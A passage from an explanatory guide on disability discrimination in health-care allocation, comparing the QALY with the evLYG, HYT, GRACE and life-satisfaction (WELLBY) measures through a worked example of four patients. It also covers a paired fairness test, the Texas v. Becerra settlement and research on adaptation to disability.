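A lawsuit has since removed part of the 2024 rule. According to AJMC (2026), 17 states sued in September 2024, arguing that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional and that HHS had exceeded its powers with the integration mandate. The mandate required states to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs, often at home instead of in an institution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. Becerra* records that an amended complaint in January 2026 focused entirely on the mandate.

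HHS then stopped defending it. In State of Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), the department and the five remaining states asked the court to strike out § 84.76, which contained the mandate, and several related passages. Their request did not include § 84.57. The judge approved the settlement on 23 September 2026. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a joint statement by groups that strongly oppose the settlement, confirms that the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule in place. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026) adds that the change applies in every state and that Section 504 remains in force.

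So § 84.57 survived the case and still binds recipients of HHS money, but it may not last. The states had asked the court to strike down the whole rule, and the settlement dismissed their remaining claims "without prejudice", so they can bring them again. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department declined to defend the government's own rules this time. But an agency would be unwise to build a system that is lawful only if § 84.57 is removed, because Section 504 would still apply. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, notes earlier findings that QALY-based programmes violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

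### A paired test

An agency can check its own system by scoring the same person twice, with and without a disability. The test works best when the agency looks at life extension and quality of life separately. Some treatments do both, but the agency can split the gain:

QALY gain = T₀ × (w₁ − w₀) + (T₁ − T₀) × w₁.

T₀ and w₀ are the years of life and health weight without treatment, and T₁ and w₁ are the values with treatment. The first term is the improvement in quality during years the person would have lived anyway, and the second is the value of the added years. If a treatment takes someone from five years at 0.5 to eight years at 0.7, they gain 1.0 QALY from better quality and 2.1 from longer life.

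1. Take a sample of real case files for each service and copy them.
2. Change only the disability in each copy. If the model reads whole records, change the traces of the disability too, such as wheelchair claims and answers about mobility. Keep the illness, the cost, the years gained and the effect of treatment on the illness the same.
3. Rank each copy against the same competitors as the original. Record how far the person moves and whether they gain or lose a place.
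4. For life extension, treat any fall in rank caused by adding a disability as a failure.
5. For quality of life, investigate falls, which may come from a questionnaire that cannot register the improvement. A rise can be fair if the disability gives the person more to gain from the service.
6. Run the test again and let the system predict the years gained for itself. Report this result separately, since the case for counting years is stronger than the case for discounting them.

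In the running example, the test gives these results for Ben and Carla:

| | Service | Change | QALYs gained | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Extends life | Remove his disability | 6.0 → 8.5 | Third → joint first |
| Carla | Improves quality of life | Add Ben's disability | 8.0 → 8.0 | Second → second |

The system passes on quality of life but fails on life extension, because one change to Ben's file would give him Carla's place.

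The test compares people within a system, so it will miss treatments that an agency has refused to everyone because most of the patients are disabled. To find them, the agency has to recalculate its refusals using a health weight for added years that leaves out unrelated disabilities, and see which become approvals. It should not combine the two results into one fairness score, because under § 84.57 Carla's pass does not make up for Ben's failure.

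## Compare the repairs proposed for the QALY

Ben loses a place because of his disability, since the QALY multiplies his ten added years by 0.60 and Ana's by 0.85. Health economists have proposed three main repairs: the equal value of life years gained (evLYG), health years in total (HYT), and generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE). All three keep the health weights but change how those weights combine with years of life.

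### evLYG: one weight for every added year

The evLYG splits the gain in the same way as the paired test and changes only the part for added years:

evLYG = T₀ × (w₁ − w₀) + (T₁ − T₀) × 0.851.

As in that test, 0 marks the years and health weight without treatment and 1 marks those with it. When Nord and colleagues proposed the idea in 1999, they counted each added year as 1, as if everyone spent it in full health. According to Healthcare Economist (2023), 0.851 is the average health weight of American adults. The figure comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices.

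In the running example, Ana and Ben each score 10 × 0.851 = 8.51. Carla and Dev gain no extra years, so they stay at 8.0 and 2.0. The places now go to Ana and Ben instead of Ana and Carla, and removing Ben's disability from his file would no longer change his score.

Carla loses her place by 0.51, a margin that depends on the constant. If each added year counted for less than 0.80, she would come first and Ana and Ben would tie for the other place. The constant therefore determines how much saving a life is worth compared with relieving pain, and the average health of American adults is an odd basis for that comparison.

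A similar shift happens when an agency uses a threshold. Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment*, estimate that a threshold of $84,000 per evLYG would match one of $100,000 per QALY. Suppose a migraine medicine costs $45,000 and adds 0.5 QALYs but no years of life. Its evLYG gain is then also 0.5, so it costs $90,000 by either measure, which passes the QALY threshold but fails the evLYG one. An agency that adjusts its threshold in this way to control spending will offset part of the repair's added cost by refusing treatments like Carla's.

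### HYT: add years and quality

The evLYG leaves out quality of life during the added years. Suppose two cancer drugs each give dying patients five more years, one at a health weight of 0.8 and the other, which has harsh side effects, at 0.4. They produce 4.0 and 2.0 QALYs, but both score 4.26 evLYGs.

Basu, Carlson and Veenstra proposed HYT in *Health Years in Total* (2020) partly to correct this. They add length of life to quality instead of multiplying the two:

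HYT = T + T_max × w.

T is how long a patient lives on a treatment, w is their health weight, and T_max is the longest survival among the treatments compared. The milder cancer drug now scores 5 + 5 × 0.8 = 9, and the harsher one scores 7.

PIPC, an American patient-advocacy group, gives an example in which patients live 2 years on treatment A and 2.5 years on treatment B. Health years in total (HYT) counts the quality of life on A for the full 2.5 years, although patients on A would be dead for the last six months. If the health weights are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, A scores 2 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 3.5 and B scores 2.5 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 4.5. B's advantage is 1.0 HYT, compared with 0.8 QALYs.

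Giving dead patients a quality of life is hard to defend, and it also causes a practical problem. Ana will die without treatment, so her HYT gain depends on how healthy she would have been during ten years she would not have lived, which can't be found in any hospital record. If her untreated health weight would have been 0.85, the same as with treatment, she gains 10 HYT. If it would have been 0.35, she gains 15.

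HYT also makes the threshold problem worse. Basu and colleagues match thresholds of $50,000 and $150,000 per QALY to $34,000 and $89,000 per HYT. A treatment that only improves quality of life gains as many HYT as QALYs, so it would have to cost 32 to 41 per cent less than under the QALY thresholds to qualify.

### GRACE: change the value of health itself

A QALY calculation treats an improvement from 0.4 to 0.5 as equal to one from 0.8 to 0.9. GRACE, which the economists Darius Lakdawalla and Charles Phelps developed, drops that assumption. It converts each health weight w into a value W(w), and then divides by the value of the person's health before they became ill, w_b:

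GRACE gain = [T₀ × (W(w₁) − W(w₀)) + (T₁ − T₀) × W(w₁)] / W(w_b).

Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, use a curve that amounts to W(w) = w^0.7178. The exponent is 1 minus 0.2822, where 0.2822 is an estimate of how strongly people dislike risks to their health. Raising w from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore counts for about 20 per cent more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

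The comparison uses an illness with two periods. Everyone survives the first period. A patient has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the second with standard treatment and is certain to survive it with a new treatment. The illness lowers the health weight by a fifth, from 1.0 to 0.8 for people without a prior disability and from 0.5 to 0.4 for people with one.

| Measure | No prior disability | Prior disability |
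|---|---|---|
| QALY | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| evLYG, with added years at 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HYT | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GRACE | 0.9 × (0.8/1.0)^0.7178 = 0.77 | 0.9 × (0.4/0.5)^0.7178 = 0.77 |

The equal GRACE results depend on two conditions. First, the curve must have constant relative risk aversion, which in practice means that W is a power of w, as it is here, so W(0.4)/W(0.5) equals W(0.8)/W(1.0). Second, a disability must lower the health weight by the same *proportion* before and after the illness. If it instead subtracts 0.2 both times, the disabled patient goes from 0.8 to 0.6, the ratio of the two weights falls from 0.80 to 0.75, and the GRACE gain falls to 0.73.

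The second condition is a serious problem for anyone using the new UK value set, which subtracts its deductions instead of applying them as percentages. Ben's disability likewise subtracts 0.25 from his health weight. If Ana was in full health before her illness and Ben was at 0.75, GRACE gives her 8.9 and him 8.5. Ben would get a place, but he would still rank behind Ana because of his disability.

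| | QALY | evLYG | HYT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8.5 | 8.51 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Ben | 6.0 | 8.51 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Carla | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Dev | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

(The HYT column assumes that Ana and Ben's illness would not have changed their quality of life had they survived untreated. The GRACE column assumes that Carla was in full health before her pain began and that Dev started at 0.50.)

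The reason for dividing by earlier health is also uncomfortable. GRACE measures how much spending people would give up for better health. In its model, a disability lowers the benefit of both living longer and having money to spend, and under the two conditions these effects cancel out. Ben's life therefore counts as much as Ana's only because the model assumes that he benefits less from money than she does. An agency that used the same model to distribute cash would have a reason to give him less.

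Lakdawalla and Doctor accept that real data may not satisfy either condition, but reply that all economic models simplify and that analysts can weigh accuracy against fairness. That is reasonable, but an agency that keeps the assumptions because they produce equal scores has made much the same choice as one that picks a constant for evLYG, and the public will find that choice harder to see. The Schaeffer Center, where both researchers work, defends GRACE against HEMA, a methods group set up by NICE, ICER and Canada's drug agency (Schaeffer Center, 2025). It cites studies in which people are not neutral about risks to their health. Those studies support using some curve, though not necessarily one that treats disabled people equally.

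### When the ranking depends on what else is available

Paulden, Sampson and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total and Equal Value*, compared three treatments, X, Y and Z, of which a patient can have only one. According to ISPOR's digest of the paper, Y ranks above X under evLYG when those are the only two options. When Z becomes available, it ranks first whether the current treatment is X or Y. But once Z is the current treatment, a reassessment can favour Y.

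The table reproduces this with invented figures. Its last three columns show each treatment's score against the current one. If a treatment does not lengthen life compared with the current one, the evLYG method uses the ordinary difference in QALYs.

| | Years | Health weight | QALYs | X is current | Y is current | Z is current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0 | −5.0 | −4.7 |
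| Y | 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 0 | **0.3** |
| Z | 14 | 0.55 | 7.7 | **7.1** | **0.9** | 0 |

When Y is current, Z adds four years, worth 3.4, but lowers quality over the ten years that patients would have lived anyway, a loss of 2.5, so Z scores 0.9 higher. When Z is current, Y shortens life, so the calculation uses QALYs, which favour Y by 0.3 whichever treatment is current. An agency that followed the scores would keep switching between Y and Z indefinitely, though nothing about the patients or the treatments had changed.

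Lakdawalla and Doctor found a similar reversal with their own figures. One new therapy beat an older one by 2.84 evLYGs and another beat it by 2.61, but when the two new therapies were compared directly, the first was worse by 0.09. The same therapies also produced a reversal under HYT.

Paulden and colleagues' main objection to HYT is that it can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not change which of the first two is better. With only Y and Z available, T_max is 14, so Y scores 10 + 14 × 0.80 = 21.2 and Z scores 21.7. Adding a treatment W, which gives patients 20 years at a health weight of 0.2, raises T_max to 20, so quality counts for more. Y then scores 26, Z scores 25 and W scores 24, so adding W has moved Y ahead of Z even though W ranks last.

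Anirban Basu conceded the point in *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences* (2024), but denied that it decides the matter. He pointed out that the same rule is central to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He argued that critics who insist on the rule call the whole field of cost-effectiveness into question. He also cited evidence that people value longer life more than better quality of life when both gains are worth the same number of QALYs, and that they may not multiply length by quality.

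The argument from Arrow is the weaker one. Arrow's condition is that society's ranking of Y and Z should depend only on how individuals rank Y and Z. HYT's ranking changes when somebody adds W to the list, which violates a different condition that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Basu's evidence about preferences is more persuasive, but it supports giving length of life more weight, and an agency can do that without letting the weight depend on which treatments are available, by fixing T_max in advance. In *Author Reply*, Paulden and colleagues repeated their advice to avoid HYT and added that a public body would struggle to defend its violations of independence in court. They prefer QALYs with extra weight for people with a stronger claim.

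### When everyone affected prefers the other policy

Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one policy to another, society should rank it higher too. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a 2004 proof by Hasman and Østerdal that any ranking which values extending life equally for everyone must sometimes violate this principle.

Suppose 100 patients will die without treatment. One programme would give each of them nine more years at a health weight of 0.8, and another would give each ten more years at 0.4. Every patient prefers the first. Compared with no treatment, the first scores 7.66 evLYGs per patient and the second 8.51, so an agency maximising evLYGs would choose the second. A later result shows that, under some standard assumptions, making every added year equally valuable in all circumstances leads to maximising life expectancy without regard to quality.

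This is a good reason not to use evLYG to choose between treatments for the same patient. It is a much weaker objection to using it for Ana and Ben, because each presumably wants the place, so there is no unanimous preference to override. An agency could avoid the conflict in the example by letting patients decide which treatment they would want, then using evLYG to decide who gets one.

### The same questionnaires underneath

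Sawhney and Thakur (2023), in *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion*, object that evLYG still relies on EQ-5D, a questionnaire that asks about problems with "usual activities" on a single day. Someone whose illness has restricted their life for years may have few problems with what is now usual for them, so their health weight can be close to the maximum, leaving little room for treatment to improve it.

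They also object to the data. ICER's 2022 assessment of two drugs for ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses people, used quality-of-life answers from 214 British patients. Many of them had stopped answering as they became sicker, which is when the answers mattered most. (Thakur works for the ALS Association, and Sawhney has advised it, so they had a stake in the assessment. The gap in the data is a problem anyway.)

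The complaint about the questionnaire applies more to some of the three repairs than to others. The evLYG can compare Ana with Ben without a questionnaire, since only their added years count, but Carla's score still depends entirely on one. HYT needs a health weight even for years after death. GRACE relies on the questionnaire most, because it also requires a reliable figure for each person's health before they became ill, which an agency may never have recorded.

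### From three options to thousands

If a committee comparing three treatments ranks them in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), members will probably notice and can discuss what to do. A system comparing 1,000 options has about 166 million sets of three, and nobody will look at them. Even if only one set in a million contained a circle, there would be about 166 circles.

Software will still produce an answer, but it may depend on something as trivial as the order of a file. Suppose a program starts with X as the current treatment, compares it with the next one on the list, keeps the winner and moves on. If the list runs Y, Z, the program adopts Y and then replaces it with Z. If the order is reversed, it adopts Z and then replaces it with Y. With HYT, whoever controls the list could also change the result by adding a treatment like W that nobody would receive. Under either system,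 a patient who asked why they had been refused Z could not be given a good reason.

The evLYG's switch between formulas also creates small jumps in the score. In another of Lakdawalla and Doctor's examples, a new treatment scores 0.0043 worse than an old one but 0.0015 better than the old one's successor, even though the successor is at least as good as the old one in every respect. If the periods are years, each difference is less than two days of healthy life. A committee would call that a tie, but software that sorts by score will rank the treatments by these differences unless someone has set a margin within which scores count as tied.

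Most of this is avoidable if the system compares every option with the same fixed alternative, which in the running example is having no place. Each person then has one evLYG score, and ranking people by score cannot produce a cycle. However, the agency must not mix scores calculated against different baselines, and it has to recalculate all of them when standard treatment changes. QALYs and GRACE avoid the problem because each option has its own total, and the gain is the difference between two totals.

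### What each repair is fit for

For a queue of named people who need life-saving treatment, evLYG is probably the best of the three. It is simple enough to explain to someone who loses out, and it removes the disability discount without assuming anything about how disability affects the value of money. If the same queue includes people like Carla, the agency should choose the constant openly and check how many places go to different people when the constant varies between, say, 0.75 and 1. The ordinary QALY, or the patient's own choice, is still better for deciding which treatment a particular person should have.

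GRACE is better suited to national decisions about drug prices, where analysts have time to test its curve and a reason to pay more for treating severe illness. An agency should not use it to rank individuals unless it has checked that disability lowers health weights proportionally. HYT is useful mainly as a second calculation when a committee worries that evLYG undervalues a treatment that improves quality of life during the years it adds. The committee should set T_max before it sees the results.

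None of the three repairs is suitable for dividing money between health care and social care. They still count only health, so Dev comes last under all three, as he did under the QALY.

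## Compute a life-satisfaction score

An agency that funds both treatment and care for people like Dev needs a broader unit than health, and many economists propose life satisfaction. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). A WELLBY is one point on this scale for one person for one year, so raising someone from 5 to 6 for three years produces 3 WELLBYs, as does raising six people by half a point for one year.

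Richard Layard, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, Paul Frijters and other economists favour life satisfaction because it can measure the benefits of a hip operation, a warm flat, a job and a befriending service in one unit, as judged by the people affected. Analysts can estimate the value of friendship from how satisfaction changes when people become less lonely. According to the *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which accompanied the British government's guidance, some researchers want life satisfaction to become the common unit for policy decisions, while others would convert it into money.

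Official guidance is more cautious. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) tells officials to keep using QALYs for health effects, to use WELLBYs mainly where no established method exists, and never to count the same benefit in both. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, its manual for judging spending proposals, says that summary figures such as benefit-cost ratios should compare only options with the same objective. That rules out many of the comparisons that make a single unit attractive, such as between a hospital ward and a housing scheme.

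### Estimating the effect of a service

The best way to find out how many WELLBYs a service produces is a randomised trial. Researchers ask the life-satisfaction question in both the group that received the service and the group that didn't, then subtract the second group's average score from the first's. If people who received the service score 0.2 points higher for two years, they have gained 0.4 WELLBYs each, on average.

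Without a trial, researchers often use panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. They can compare a person's answers before and after an event, such as losing a job, and adjust for other changes. An evaluation by the Scottish Government took its effect size from Understanding Society, a panel of around 100,000 British residents. HM Treasury lists estimates that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of lost income, and that going from moderate to mild loneliness raises it by 0.7 points. It has high confidence in the first figure but says causation is unclear for the second. Dissatisfied people may withdraw from their friends, so a befriending service might raise satisfaction by less than 0.7 points.

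Effects on life satisfaction also fade. In an invented example from the guidance, one programme costs £2,000 a person and raises satisfaction by 0.8 points at first, but by an average of 0.63 over the year. Another costs £550 a person and averages 0.55. The second is better value, at £1,000 per WELLBY compared with about £3,200 for the first.

A life-satisfaction survey would miss some benefits. For example, a safer road junction may save a life every few years without making any driver noticeably more satisfied.

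### How the Treasury reached £13,000

HM Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The central figure is the midpoint of two estimates.

The lower one starts from the government's value for a QALY, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and HM Treasury assumed that a state as bad as death corresponds to 1. One QALY is then worth seven points for a year, so

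value of a WELLBY = £70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023.

The higher estimate uses the effect of income on life satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a one-point gain is worth income divided by β, the strength of that effect. HM Treasury used average earnings of £30,673 and a β of 1.96, which gives £15,649.

The value of a point depends heavily on that choice of β. The *Wellbeing discussion paper* considers 0.35 to 0.50 the most robust estimate of income's long-run effect. But a β of 0.35 would make one point worth around £80,000, more than the roughly £70,000 the government assigns to a year of life. The paper rejected such values partly because they clashed with existing government figures. Consistency is a sensible aim for a finance ministry, but it makes the £13,000 figure closer to a convention than a measurement of what people would pay.

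The figure is still current. The 2026 Green Book refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records a Commons exchange in June in which an MP asked the Chancellor whether she would update that guidance. The Chancellor pointed to the 2021 document and announced no revision.

Analysts must update the value of a WELLBY themselves by multiplying it by the growth factor for prices and by the growth factor for real GDP per head raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 25 per cent since 2019 and real GDP per head by 2 per cent, a WELLBY would be worth about £16,700. *Social impact made simpler* (2024) gives £15,300, which is the consultancy State of Life's own adjustment for inflation.

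### The neutral point

Carla's gain is easy to calculate. Treatment raises her from 4.5 to 6.0 for 20 years, which is 30 WELLBYs. Dev gains 0.2 points for 20 years, or 4 WELLBYs, because he already reports a 7. (Whether his 7 reflects adaptation to his disability is a separate problem.)

Saving a life is harder to score, because a dead person has no life satisfaction to subtract. Analysts use the neutral point, the level at which an extra year counts as neither good nor bad. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the usual formula. Without discounting, and leaving out the grief that family and friends are spared, it is

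WELLBYs from added years = Σ (Wₜ − N),

where Wₜ is the person's satisfaction in year t and N is the neutral point. Ana and Ben would each live ten years at 7.0, so each scores 10 × (7 − N).

| Neutral point | Ana and Ben, each | Carla | Dev | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 4 | Ana and Ben |
| 1 (HM Treasury's assumption) | 60 | 30 | 4 | Ana and Ben |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 4 | Three-way tie |
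| 5 | 20 | 30 | 4 | Carla, and either Ana or Ben |

The patients are the same in every row. The neutral point also affects the money value. If HM Treasury had set the neutral point at 5 instead of 1, its lower estimate would have been £23,386 per WELLBY.

A neutral point of 5 seems natural because someone in the middle of the scale is presumably neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but the formula would then count extending life as a harm for the many people who report less than 5. A neutral point of 0 avoids this, but it implies that no life could be bad for the person living it, even one of constant agony. Dupret and Plant think any number in between lacks a theoretical justification. They suggest that on a life-satisfaction view of welfare, people might choose their own neutral point. That would be unworkable in a queue for treatment, because anyone who chose 0 would improve their chances.

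The eight survey estimates that Dupret and Plant collected range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a small British pilot, people put "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 on average, but were indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The estimate of 0.56 comes from asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life is worse than dying. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, gave 2.39 or 2.54, depending on whether it asked about death or non-existence.

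For an agency deciding whose life to extend, the questions about death seem most relevant, and the answers to those were all below 3. The one estimate above 6 comes from asking what level would be "minimally acceptable" for living another year, which people could easily take as a question about standards. So the evidence favours giving the places to Ana and Ben. But most of the samples are tiny, and several of the surveys are unpublished. Dupret and Plant sensibly recommend showing how results change with the neutral point.

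### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. If that assumption is wrong, comparing averages can rank two options incorrectly. Suppose the two tenants in one housing scheme both answer 6, and the two in another answer 3 and 8. The first scheme has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the steps near the top of the scale are larger, answers of 3, 6 and 8 might correspond to true levels of 2, 4 and 7. The second scheme would then have the higher average, 4.5 against 4.

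In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that relabelling the scale in this way can reverse virtually any result based on such data. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied by working out when a reversal is possible. If one group has at least as large a share of people at or above every point on the scale, relabelling cannot make it score lower than the other. In the housing example, the first scheme has more people at 6 or above, but the second has more at 8 or above, so relabelling can change their order.

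Bond and Lang's objection also applies within each answer, since people who give the same answer may not be equally satisfied. If the people who answer 6 are all close to 5 in one group and all close to 7 in the other, the published scores hide a real difference. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) asked people to place themselves more precisely within their chosen answer. The finer scores gave nearly the same results as the whole numbers, so this seems to be a minor problem in practice.

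They also measured how uneven the steps on the scale are, using a sample of 1,268 British adults. They told half the sample to treat the scale as evenly spaced and compared the two halves' answers. They also had people rate their height and weight from 0 to 10 before giving the real measurements, and draw the gaps between answers with sliders. On an index where 0 means perfectly even steps and 1 means a single jump, the four methods gave values between 0.105 and 0.151. Scale use was only mildly uneven, but the methods gave different results for which steps were longer, so an agency cannot simply correct for the unevenness.

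Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 72 economics papers. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of all the estimates, but only 18 per cent if the relabelling was no more uneven than people's actual scale use. Among the papers' main results, those that were statistically significant almost never reversed under such mild relabelling. The 2026 version, *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, covers more than 40,000 estimates and concludes that direction and significance are largely robust, whereas the relative sizes of effects are not. (The 2025 version was more pessimistic about significance.)

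A money value depends on the relative size of effects. In studies that compare different people at one time, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unemployment had on average 2.37 times the effect of a one-unit change in the logarithm of income. Taken literally, this means a person's income would have to rise about elevenfold to make up for being unemployed. Mild relabelling changes that figure to anywhere from about fourfold to 27-fold.

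*A Happy Probability* (2024) is more optimistic. It argues that people who want to convey their feelings accurately have good reason to treat the steps as equal, and concludes from a review of the evidence that any departures are too small to change most practical conclusions. That is reassuring for an agency that only wants to know whether a service helps. A ranking is more sensitive to such departures because it depends on how much each person gains.

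In the running example, suppose the neutral point is 3, close to the survey average. Ana and Ben then score 40 each and Carla 30. If the steps from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 are each twice as long as the others, all three tie at 50. That unevenness scores 0.11 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, about the same as the scale use they measured.

### Does everyone mean the same by 7?

Even if the steps on the scale are equal for each person, one person's steps may be longer than another's. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues address this with calibration questions, in which everyone rates the same thing, such as how dark a circle is. Differences in these ratings show differences in how people use the scale. Their 2023 study found substantial differences, and correcting for them changed some results in wellbeing research but not others.

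Suppose most people rate two test items 2 and 8, but Carla rates them 4 and 7. Her answers cover three points where most people's cover six, so her reported gain of 1.5 points corresponds to 3.0 on the usual scale. Her treatment would be worth 60 WELLBYs instead of 30, which would put her ahead of Ana and Ben at any neutral point above 1. The correction assumes that she rates her life the way she rates circles, which is hard to check. It also assumes equal steps, and Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest that future research address both problems together.

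A different habit, such as always answering one point too low, does less damage when a service improves someone's life, because the error appears in both the before and after scores and cancels out. The error remains when the service saves a life. If Ben were as satisfied as Ana but habitually answered 6 instead of 7, his claim would count for 10 fewer WELLBYs and rank below hers.

These habits matter less in a large randomised trial, where chance spreads them evenly between the groups, than in a system that ranks named applicants by their own answers. It would be safer for such a system to use average effects from trials, and to use individual answers only to check whether the service worked.

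### A discount for people with low satisfaction

Ben's disability does not lower his life satisfaction, so his added years now count as much as Ana's. The score instead discounts added years for people who are dissatisfied with their lives, including many with lasting depression.

Suppose a patient with Ana's illness has long been depressed and would live ten more years at a satisfaction of 4 if saved. With a neutral point of 2, saving this patient counts as 20 WELLBYs, compared with 50 for saving Ana. With a neutral point of 5, it counts as −10, and the system would leave the place empty rather than give it to this patient. As with the QALY, the same patient could still rank highly for a service that improved their life, since a rise from 4 to 6 for ten years counts as 20 WELLBYs at any neutral point.

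Switching to WELLBYs would not solve an agency's legal problem either. Depression can count as a disability, so an American hospital that gave this patient lower priority because of it would probably break the same federal rule, § 84.57, that protects Ben from the QALY.

The evLYG's fix would also work here if an agency credited every added year with the same number of points above neutral. The depressed patient would then tie with Ana and Ben. The agency would still have to choose that number, and in the running example any value below 3 points a year would put Carla first.

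## Check the life-satisfaction score for adaptation

Personal help and equipment would let Dev do far more than he can now, but he already rates his life satisfaction at 7 and would rate it at 7.2 with help. Over 20 years, that gain is worth only 4 WELLBYs. Even a place that raised him to 10, the top of the scale, would add 60 WELLBYs, which only ties with Ana and Ben at HM Treasury's neutral point. A system that maximises gains in satisfaction will tend to pass over people who have come to terms with a bad situation.

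Dev could have arrived at a 7 in different ways. His life may really be going well, because he has learned new skills or come to care more about things he can do. He may have lowered his hopes to fit poor options. Or he may feel no better than when he first became disabled, but now give a 7 to a life he would once have called a 5. Researchers use "adaptation" for the return of reported wellbeing towards its earlier level, and "rescaling" or "scale shift" for a change in how someone uses the answer scale. We cannot tell from his answer alone which of these happened, and they have different implications for whether he should get a place.

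### What happens after people become disabled

In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that people paralysed in accidents were clearly less happy than others, though their average rating was still above the middle of the scale. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 accident victims and 22 others for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The team asked about present happiness only once, so they could not observe anybody recovering. Yet the study is the origin of a claim often made in popular accounts, that people recover completely from paralysis. The psychologist Dan Gilbert told the audience of a popular talk that winners and paraplegics were equally happy after a year. Collins's *How happy is a paraplegic* reproduces his admission that he had misstated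 the facts.

Panel surveys can show whether people recover. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two of them to follow 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled. Their wellbeing fell by a moderate to large 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. According to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*, the results held when Lucas controlled for changes in employment and income.

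Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more recovery in the same surveys. They studied Britons who were too sick or disabled to work, and treated the disability as moderate if people could still manage everyday activities such as housework and climbing stairs, and as severe if they could not. Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, their equation is

life satisfaction = α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P),

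where D is 1 if a person is disabled now and P is the share of the previous three years they spent disabled. The effect on someone newly disabled is α₁, and the effect on someone who has been disabled throughout is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. On a scale from 1 to 7, moderate disability lowered satisfaction by 0.41 points at first and by 0.20 after three years, so people had recovered about half the loss. For severe disability the loss shrank from 0.60 to 0.41, a recovery of about a third.

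These estimates come from a fixed-effects model, which compares people only with themselves at other times. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a random-effects model, which also compares different people, they no longer found a recovery. They suspect that Lucas found so little adaptation because his method was closer to random effects. Their figures support the fixed-effects model. In the random-effects model, three past years of disability appear to lower satisfaction by 0.65 points even in people who are no longer disabled, compared with only 0.06 in the fixed-effects model. Most likely, people who spend years disabled were often less satisfied beforehand, so comparing them with other people makes it look as if they failed to recover.

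The size of the recovery is uncertain. Among people who stayed in the survey throughout, Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate of adaptation to severe disability rises to more than 60 per cent. It is also hard to date the start of a disability when the illness is gradual. A separate plot of people disabled by accidents avoids that problem. It shows life satisfaction falling by nearly 2 points, with slightly more than half of the loss regained two years later, but the sample was tiny.

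Dev is not typical of people who have been disabled for a long time. In the British survey, the 129 people who reported a disability every year averaged about 4.3 out of 7 for satisfaction, compared with 5.3 for people who never reported one. A satisfaction score would therefore reflect much of the disadvantage of most people in that group, but it is likely to miss those who have coped best.

How well people adapt to disability depends partly on their personality. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) tracked 307 people who became disabled and found that, after four years, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than moderately disagreeable ones. If help would leave an agreeable person and a disagreeable person equally satisfied, a system that ranked people by expected gain in satisfaction would put the disagreeable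 person first.

People also don't necessarily get used to going without help they need. *Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities* reports a survey of 536 disabled people who lived alone, in which those with an unmet need for help with daily activities were significantly less satisfied with their lives. The survey measured people only once, and those with unmet needs may already have been in worse health. Still, it gives some reason to doubt a prediction that personal help would raise someone's satisfaction by only 0.2 points.

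### Unemployment and poverty

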